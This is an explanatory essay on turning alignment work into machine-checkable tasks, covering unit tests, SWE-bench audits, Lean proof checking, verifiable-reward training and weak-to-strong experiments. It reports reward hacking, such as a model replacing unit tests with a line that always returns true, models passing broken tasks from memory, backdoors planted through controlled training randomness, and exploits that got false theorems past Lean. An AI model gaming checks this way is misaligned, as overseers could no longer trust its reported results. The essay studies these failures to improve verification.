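# Turning alignment work into tasks a machine can check

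## What does it mean for a machine to check a task?

A checker is a program that takes the output of a task and returns a verdict or a score without human judgement. For example, unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof assistant such as Lean, which is software for writing formal mathematics, checks each step of a proof. A task is machine-checkable when it has a checker that takes few resources to run and is rarely wrong.

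Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would like to hand much of their work to AI systems and have machines check the results. How much they can hand over depends on which tasks a machine can check and what the result of a check shows about the work.

### Wish, specification, output, checker

Suppose a clinic manager wants the patient list ordered so that the receptionist can find anyone quickly. That is the wish. She asks for a sorting function, and her specification is that, given a list of names, the function must return a list in which every name comes at or after the previous one in the alphabet. A programmer or an AI model then writes the code, which is the output. The checker is another program that runs this code on, say, a thousand random lists and compares each pair of adjacent names in the results.

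The manager's specification does not require the returned list to contain the same names as the original, so a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it and passes the checker. A better specification, which rules this function out, has two conditions. For an input a₁, …, aₙ, the function must return b₁, …, bₙ such that bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1, and the b's must be a rearrangement of the a's. Even when the specification is right, the checker can be too weak. It will pass a function that breaks only on lists of more than 10,000 names if none of the thousand test lists is that long. And a function that meets both conditions on every input may still not give the receptionist the order they need, because many computers by default place lower-case letters after capitals and so file "de Vries" after "Zimmermann".

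A program can often check whether an output meets its written specification, but rerunning that check does not show whether the specification expresses what someone wanted. Shah, in the lecture slides *The Problem of AI Alignment*, describes a good deal of AI research as work on meeting a specification. For example, a search algorithm finds a path to a given goal state, and a robot finds a plan that minimises a given cost function. The slides add that the right specification becomes much harder to provide as tasks grow more complex. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, makes the same point with King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets his wish. A checker that tested each touched object for gold would have passed them all, including his food and his daughter.

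This leads to two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes an output that does not do what the person wanted, like the empty list. A false rejection occurs when it fails an output that does. For example, the clinic's manager asked only for surnames in order and would accept either Anna Smith or Ben Smith first. If the checker compares results with a stored list that has Anna first, it will fail a function that puts Ben first. Both errors are defined by what the person wanted, so a checker can make them even when it applies its specification perfectly. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on the scores that steer a model's training, describes both rewards for behaviour the programmer did not want and penalties for behaviour the programmer did want. In one of its examples, a model is rewarded for passing unit tests but can also earn the reward by replacing the tests with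 a line that always returns "true".

A checker can avoid all false acceptances by rejecting everything, or all false rejections by accepting everything, so either error rate means little without the other.

### Is checking easier than doing?

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, begins with the usual illustration, Sudoku. Solving the puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a filled grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are still there. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme case, recovering two primes of a thousand digits each from their product. Finding them is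 practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Sorting has a smaller gap. Putting a million names in order takes about twenty million comparisons, while confirming the order takes one pass through the list, plus a count to check that no name is missing.

Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. As Wei points out, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. In another of Wei's examples, anyone can propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a general population.

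Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he worked on alignment at OpenAI, nevertheless defends "evaluation is easier than generation" as a very general principle. People can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, or compare smartphones they could never build. For research, his evidence comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Writing such a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours or more and reviewing it about twelve, yet the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highest. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because if a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees choosing at random would already agree on about 62% of them. Committees that agree can also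 both be wrong, since they can overlook the same mistake. Leike himself limits the claim to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

He also appeals to theoretical computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that fast. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems with quick checks cannot be solved quickly. This gives the slogan only limited support, because every problem in NP has a quick check by definition. The conjecture doesn't tell us whether a piece of alignment research is like those problems.

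The slogan can fail completely outside NP, where generating a solution may be trivial even though verifying one is impossible in general. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. People who expect to delegate research to AI can reasonably reply that a client who orders a program that stops doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can accept only those that plainly stop, for example because they contain no loops, and send back the rest. This rejects some programs that would have stopped, but she may accept that if she can order again. Or she can demand a proof along with the program, since checking a given proof is mechanical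 even when finding it was hard. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare the related tasks of discovering true statements about a program's behaviour and checking statements already supplied. They argue that discovery is harder, but they also prove a version of Rice's theorem for both.

The difficulty returns when the supplier is trying to get a bad program through. Such a supplier will look for a program that clearly seems to stop but does not. The client's test then has to work on every program the supplier might choose, because the supplier needs only one to get past it. Similarly, in software security, it is easier to write a secure program than to establish that a stranger's program is secure.

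Optimists reply that a second AI system can search for flaws, which are usually easy to confirm once pointed out. A critic that claims a program has a security hole, for example, can prove it by breaking in. This is true and useful, but a safety decision requires confirming that no flaws remain, which is a different task from confirming a reported flaw. Optimists also note that they have seen few flaws that stay hard to recognise after someone explains them. Sceptics answer that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so not having seen them is weak evidence. The optimists' best response is to study fields where the truth eventually comes out, as it does when an attack on software succeeds, and to measure how long reviewers took to see the problem.

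Leike grants part of the sceptics' case. He says inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and he gives an example from alignment work. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the numbers were controlled will find nothing wrong in the training code. Leike also leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer is afraid to run it. He suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be less work.

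### What makes a task easy to check

Wei breaks ease of verification into five conditions, with training in mind. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, so the quality and quantity of scores matter a great deal. His conditions are these:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
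3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The score ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

The sorting function does well on the first three conditions, and on the fourth once someone has repaired the specification. A plain pass or fail does not meet the fifth, but Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score, so the function could be graded by the share of test lists it sorts correctly. He concludes from the five conditions that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this the verifier's law. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions,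 scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, which meets all five conditions.

The word "law" overstates Wei's evidence. He does not measure the proportionality, and his main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. He notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that do not would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-check tasks on which the law could have failed. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) raises a related worry about HCAST, a benchmark used to measure how long a task AI systems can manage. It argues that such benchmarks may overstate what the systems can do on long pieces of work because they include too few tasks that are hard to evaluate. Wei's account is still a persuasive explanation of why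 progress comes faster where checking is easy, since easy checks allow many more rounds of learning.

His fourth condition does not distinguish between two sources for the check. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates problems that anyone can verify, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from problems that become verifiable only with privileged information, such as competition mathematics for someone who has the official answers. In the sorting problem, the rule that neighbours must be in order, with no names lost, is part of the problem itself, so it can check lists nobody has ever sorted, while comparison with a stored list works only for inputs that somebody has already sorted.

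Wei treats the answer key as a way of improving verification by doing some research in advance. Answer keys work very well for training because a model can practise on thousands of solved problems. An open problem has no key, and if there is no other way to check it, a model's success on solved problems is at best indirect evidence about its answer to the open one. Recently completed research can provide some keys. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest testing models on research projects that people completed after the models' training data ends, so that evaluators have results the models haven't seen.

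### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, taken from Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. One of their examples is drawing conclusions from a research paper. A machine can't necessarily check a crisp task. For example, mathematicians may agree on whether a proof is correct even if it is written in ordinary prose that no program can read.

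A fuzzy task can still be easy. People recognise buses in pictures without trouble, though hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus. They can label a million pictures, and a program can then score a model against the labels, so reliable human judgement can provide an answer key even without a definition. Problems arise with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. If judges err at random, asking more of them helps. If they share a mistake, more judges repeat it, the answer key contains it, and a model trained on that key learns it. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence, so a poll of them would have supported its existence.

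A single task can also combine parts a machine can check with parts that need human judgement. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, produces a count of failures. But as Bowkis and colleagues observe, somebody still has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the setting and interpret what the model did, and each choice affects how meaningful the count is.

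### The ceiling on human supervision

Machine checking matters for alignment because human judgement limits what people can teach a model by judging its work. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) points out that AI progress lets models attempt harder tasks but doesn't help people reliably evaluate harder tasks. He expects the method to start failing once the models overtake the evaluators. A checker might raise that limit, since a proof assistant can confirm a proof that no human reader could follow. Leike also claims that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, so people with AI assistants could judge research they could not have done themselves. In a 2022 essay, he concedes that examples from other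 fields do not establish this, but argues that if it were false, human researchers would be in trouble too, because nobody could recognise a solution when a colleague found one. However, even people who can judge a piece of work well with AI assistance may not be able to turn their judgement into a program. In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025, though it had found ways to measure progress with a score in several areas of alignment research.

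## How do unit tests, proof checkers and verifiable rewards work, and how often do they err?

### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on a sample of inputs, so a pass is direct evidence only about those inputs. The Python function below is supposed to identify leap years by checking whether the year is divisible by 4, and four tests follow it.

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024)
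assert not is_leap(2023)
assert is_leap(1996)
assert is_leap(2000)
```

The function passes all four tests but wrongly returns "true" for 1900. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. The test suite looks reasonable because it covers ordinary leap years, a non-leap year and a century year, and it runs every line of the function, which is a common measure of how thorough a suite is.

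Testing on random inputs helps, but it can easily miss rare faults. If a function is wrong on a share p of its inputs, n independent random tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The leap-year function is wrong for three years in every 400, so p is 0.0075. Ten random years miss the fault 93% of the time, a hundred miss it 47% of the time, and it takes about 400 to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%. For a fault that affects one input in a million, reaching 5% takes about three million tests. Testing awkward cases such as 1900 works much better, but a programmer who thinks of 1900 while writing the tests would probably have written the function correctly too.

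Much of the evidence on how often tests err in practice comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built on real repairs to open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a request, such as a bug report, and the code as it stood before a human developer resolved it, then writes its own change. That change must pass every test in two groups: tests that failed before the developer's repair and passed after it, and older tests that should pass throughout. The model never sees the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

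Many faults remained after this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

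Most of these faults cause false rejections. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that the request didn't specify. For example, the tests for one repair to Pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The original developer chose that name and the request never mentions it, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the request didn't describe. One change to the mathematics library SymPy, for example, fixed three issues, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

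The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where false rejections are most likely. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Selecting failures also hid false acceptances, because a problem looks solved when a weak test suite passes a bad repair.

Unfair tests can also reward memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from the request alone. One problem involved the web framework Django, and its tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the request did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for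 at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later retracted that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%, again because of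 ambiguous requests and over-narrow tests.

This time OpenAI looked for false acceptances. The agents named weak tests, which let incomplete work through, as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. The other categories were overly strict tests, requests that omit something the tests require, and misleading requests, all of which mostly cause false rejections. The two reviews differed most over weak tests, which suggests that false acceptances are harder to notice than false rejections. A false acceptance looks like a success, so there is no failed attempt to prompt an investigation.

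The benchmark's scores also show that models were passing broken tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to satisfy a strict test, and others may come from weak tests or memorized solutions. We can't tell which from the score alone.

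*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found false acceptances among patches, the code changes that AI tools submit. Some passed every one of the developers' tests but were still incorrect. Of the patches it classed as certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made faulty extra changes to the program's behaviour. *SWE-ABS* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen the tests automatically in two stages. The first traces which code a repair affects and writes tests for any of it that the old suite never runs. The second generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the old suite, then writes new tests to reject them. Only the second stage would help with the leap-year function, because the four tests already run every line. The faulty function is a plausible wrong answer of this kind, and catching it would require testing a year such as 1900.

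These audits count tasks with faulty tests. They don't measure the chance that a particular verdict is wrong, which also depends on how often the submitter's work is correct. Suppose a test suite passes 80% of correct patches and 5% of incorrect ones. If a weak programmer submits 1,000 patches and 100 are correct, the suite passes 80 correct patches and 45 incorrect ones, so more than a third of the accepted patches are wrong. If a strong programmer submits 1,000 patches and 800 are correct, the suite passes 640 correct patches and 10 incorrect ones, so under 2% of the accepted patches are wrong.

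### Proof assistants

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, which no set of tests can do. Here is a short theorem in Lean, which states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

- `theorem even_add_even` gives the result a name.
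- `(a b : Nat)` means that the theorem is about any two natural numbers, a and b.
- `(ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k)` is an assumption with the label ha. It reads "there exists a k such that a equals 2k", so a is even. The assumption hb does the same for b.
- `∃ n, a + b = 2 * n` is the claim, that the sum is also twice some number.
- `:= by` ends the statement and begins the proof.
- The two `obtain` lines take the numbers k and m that the assumptions promise and give names to the matching equations.
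- `exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩` offers k + m as the n in the claim. It then calls `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, to show that a + b equals 2(k + m).

The theorem statement before `:= by` is the specification, and the proof after it is the output. To know what the theorem establishes, a reader must read the statement and the definitions it uses, but can ignore the proof, even if it is a hundred thousand lines long.

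Each command in the proof, which Lean users call a tactic, builds a piece of a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's core language. A small program called the kernel then checks the term and does nothing else. If a bug in a tactic such as `omega` produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it. Lean's documentation therefore states that bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness, which means that it never accepts a false theorem.

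The user still has to trust the axioms, which are the statements Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard ones, but a file can add more, and an axiom that contradicts the others makes every theorem provable. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets an unfinished proof go through with a warning, so a careful reviewer looks for it and for unexpected axioms. The user also has to trust the kernel and the wording of the theorem. The wording matters because the kernel would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, and Lean's reference manual says that a check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning.

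In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to get false theorems past Lean. The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July describe a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious program could exploit the fault to make the kernel accept any theorem. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from sources that may be dishonest.

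A fault that Lean's developers fixed six days later did affect comparator, according to the notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the developers' account of it. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and had published it. The disproof contained no `sorry` and depended on a fault in how the kernel handled certain definitions. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the fault. Nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, did not have the same fault, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker still makes a false proof harder to construct, because the proof has to pass both checkers.

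Other parts of the system can also fail, even when the kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked because of a fault in code that handles text. The security firm found the fault in September while testing GPT-5.6 for code review.

Somebody had to build each of these false proofs deliberately to exploit a fault in the software. Proof checkers appear to accept a mathematician's honest mistake only very rarely. The risk is greater when whoever supplies the proof only needs it to pass. AI helped with all three discoveries, so a capable model could probably find such faults when it is supposed to be proving theorems. Developers can use the same ability to find and repair the faults sooner.

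False rejections mostly happen before a proof reaches the kernel. The kernel should accept any complete, correct formal proof unless the computer runs out of time or memory. But mathematicians write most proofs in prose, which Lean cannot check until someone translates it. Until recently, translation took so much work that mathematicians did not use proof assistants for most current research.

### AI proving in 2026

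AI systems can now find proofs and do much of that translation. Lean hosts a public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, where Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, ranks first with 264 solved. Most of the problems are not open, and comparator checks every submission automatically. According to Lean's description of the benchmark, the organisers hoped that most of the problems would be too hard for publicly available models at launch.

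Models have also been tested on research-level problems. In June 2026, Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven out of ten basically right. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each result came with a Lean proof, and OpenAI had seen no progress on the main question in any of the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's model generated the arguments, while its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

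In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to translate it into formal language and check it. For this result, at least, translating and checking the proof took about a fifth as long as finding it.

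A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, with an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro per result. Many of the manuscripts included Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof.

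OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. A reader can easily miss such an error in a long manuscript, but Lean's kernel would reject the step where the argument fails. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification.

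The 42% is an average, and the share may be far lower among the results a specialist cares about. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He thought seven were notable, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Referees have to check the rest through ordinary peer review, and a model can produce manuscripts much faster than they can read them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

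Readers can still be unsure what a Lean proof confirms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of the Navier–Stokes proof that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge published on the day of the October release. The team showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code represents a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but Lean's kernel has not checked the argument in the paper, which is the one mathematicians are trying to read.

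On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians cannot check the claim.

### Rewards from a checker

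Developers also use checkers to train models. In verifiable-reward reinforcement learning (RLVR), the scores that steer training come from a checker. The aim is to choose the model's adjustable parameters, θ, so as to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a task from the training set and y is an output the model produces for it. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the checker passes the output and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over tasks and outputs. The model is π_θ, which assigns a probability to every possible output, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's. The number β sets the penalty for this movement, and some developers set β to zero.

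The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Its developers used the method on mathematics problems with known answers and on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the approach famous. Its preliminary version, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length from rule-based rewards, without human examples of reasoning. During training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

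DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model learns by comparing several of its own attempts at the same question. One update works like this:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question and the checker passes two of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.
2. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
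3. Each answer receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. For the two that passed this is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. For the six that failed it is (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
4. Training adjusts the model to make every token, or short piece of text, in the passing answers more likely and every token in the failing answers less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

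The method limits the size of each step. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. For each token, training maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When ε is 0.2, a common choice, the objective stops increasing once a token in a passing answer has become 20% more likely, or a token in a failing answer has become 20% less likely.

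If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group, so developers look for questions the model solves only some of the time. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a bad step in a passing answer becomes more likely along with the good ones.

This calculation treats a checker's mistakes as correct verdicts, and in some groups they have a large effect. If a share p of the answers passes, each passing answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as passes become rarer. False acceptances therefore have the greatest effect on questions the model cannot yet solve. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker passes one, that answer's advantage is √7, or +2.65, well above the +1.73 for a correct answer in the earlier example. False rejections have the greatest effect on questions the model has nearly mastered.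 If all eight answers are correct and the checker fails one, that answer's advantage is −2.65.

Random errors do less damage than this might suggest. If the checker passes wrong answers with probability a and fails right ones with probability b, a model that answers correctly with probability q earns an average reward of

(1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, a higher q still earns a higher reward. If a is 5% and b is 20%, the average reward rises by 0.75 for every unit of q, so training still favours correct answers, but the signal is weaker. Developers therefore have good reason to train with imperfect checkers. This reasoning holds if every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. If one recognisable kind of wrong answer passes reliably, the model can learn to produce it, which is called reward hacking.

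For mathematics, the checker is often a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the one on file. It may reject "0.5" when the file has "1/2", and it will accept a right answer reached through bad reasoning or luck. If a model guesses at random eight times on a multiple-choice question with four options, it will get two right on average. With two right, the update would be the same as in the worked example, and each lucky guess would receive +1.73.

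Researchers have since applied the method to stricter checkers and changed how it updates the model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists several families of theorem-proving models, including DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, as examples of training and search with a proof assistant. A lucky guess earns no reward there, because the model has to supply the whole argument. DAPO, a 2025 variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves out groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails. Dr. GRPO, another 2025 variant, drops the division by the standard deviation, because it gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

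Ding and colleagues rank formal verifiers as the best way to verify research, with executable tests below them and human judgement and model opinion near the bottom. The ranking reflects how much passing each kind of check establishes about an output, but a proof assistant can only check work that someone has written in a formal language.

| Checker | Cost per check | What a pass guarantees | Typical error |
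|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Usually seconds to minutes of computing, after someone has written the tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | False rejection of correct code that differs from the developer's version; false acceptance of code that fails on untested inputs |
| Proof assistant | Often seconds, longer for large proofs; translating a prose proof can take hours or far more | The formal statement follows from the axioms, if the kernel is sound | A correct proof of a statement that misses the intended meaning; rarely, a false proof that exploits a software fault |
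| Comparison with a known answer, as a reward in RLVR | A fraction of a second, repeated over a very large number of attempts | The final answer matches the one on file | False acceptance of a lucky guess or bad reasoning; false rejection of a right answer in an unexpected form |

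## How can an alignment question be given a machine-checkable answer?

Alignment questions rarely have known answers. Nobody can look up whether a new model has a hidden goal, or whether today's training methods will work on models that know more than their supervisors. Researchers therefore substitute a related question whose answer they know or can measure, so that a program can compute a score. They may withhold a known answer, plant a fault for someone to find, score a particular behaviour, or ask for a prediction of an experiment's result. Each of these methods relies on the assumption that success on the substitute carries over to the original question, which the checker does not test.

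### Withholding a known answer

Researchers can't measure directly how well people would supervise models whose work they cannot reliably judge, because nobody would have the right answers to mark the models against. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of the problem that they could mark. Working at OpenAI, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. For any task with known answers, the experiment has three steps:

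1. Train the small model on correct answers. This weak teacher then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. Train the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels without showing it the correct answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it does with full supervision. Its score is the ceiling.

A program marks all three models on test questions. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

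PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of the questions correctly and the fully supervised model answers 80%. If a new training method brings the student to 75%, the student's PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the fully supervised model has a PGR of 1.

A student can beat its teacher because it may already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, when it learned to predict large amounts of text. The labels then only have to show it which task to do. The share of the gap it closed varied greatly between tasks. On language tasks such as judging sentiment, the median PGR was about 25% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, and it rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions. PGR was close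 to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest teachers, and usually about 10% on reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use reward modelling to align models, so that low result is the most relevant one. In follow-up experiments, the research group EleutherAI found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one of the methods it tried, a version of the confidence reward.

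The design assumes that a strong model learns from a small model's labels in roughly the way it would learn from human ones. Burns and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. Their student models had difficulty reproducing a small model's mistakes, and larger students reproduced fewer of them. Second, the pretraining text contained many examples of people doing the tested tasks well, which may have made the students' abilities unusually easy to elicit. Text written by people contains no such examples of superhuman work. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also reports larger improvements when teacher and student are close in size, so success across a small size gap may not predict success across a large one.

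The formula can also mislead when the gap is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) used a 500-question mathematics test on which one teacher scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, a gap of only 41 questions. A student's score of about 15% would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 0.2 in PGR. The paper repeated the comparison on a test about ten times as large and found similar results. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one teacher scored 89.4% on a common-sense test and the fully supervised student scored only 89.1%. The denominator is then negative, so a student that scored 90%, higher than both, would have a PGR of −2. The paper treats the measure as invalid in such cases.

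A ceiling that is too low can also make a method look better than it is. In the earlier example, if careless training had left the fully supervised model at 76%, the same student's PGR would have been 0.94. Whoever is trying to raise the score should therefore not control the teacher or the ceiling. With both fixed, the design produces a score without human judges, and Anthropic has since used it to test how well AI agents do alignment research.

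### Planting a fault

Alignment auditing means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular fault, and auditors who do not know the fault try to find it. The checker compares the auditors' conclusion with the record of what the first team did.

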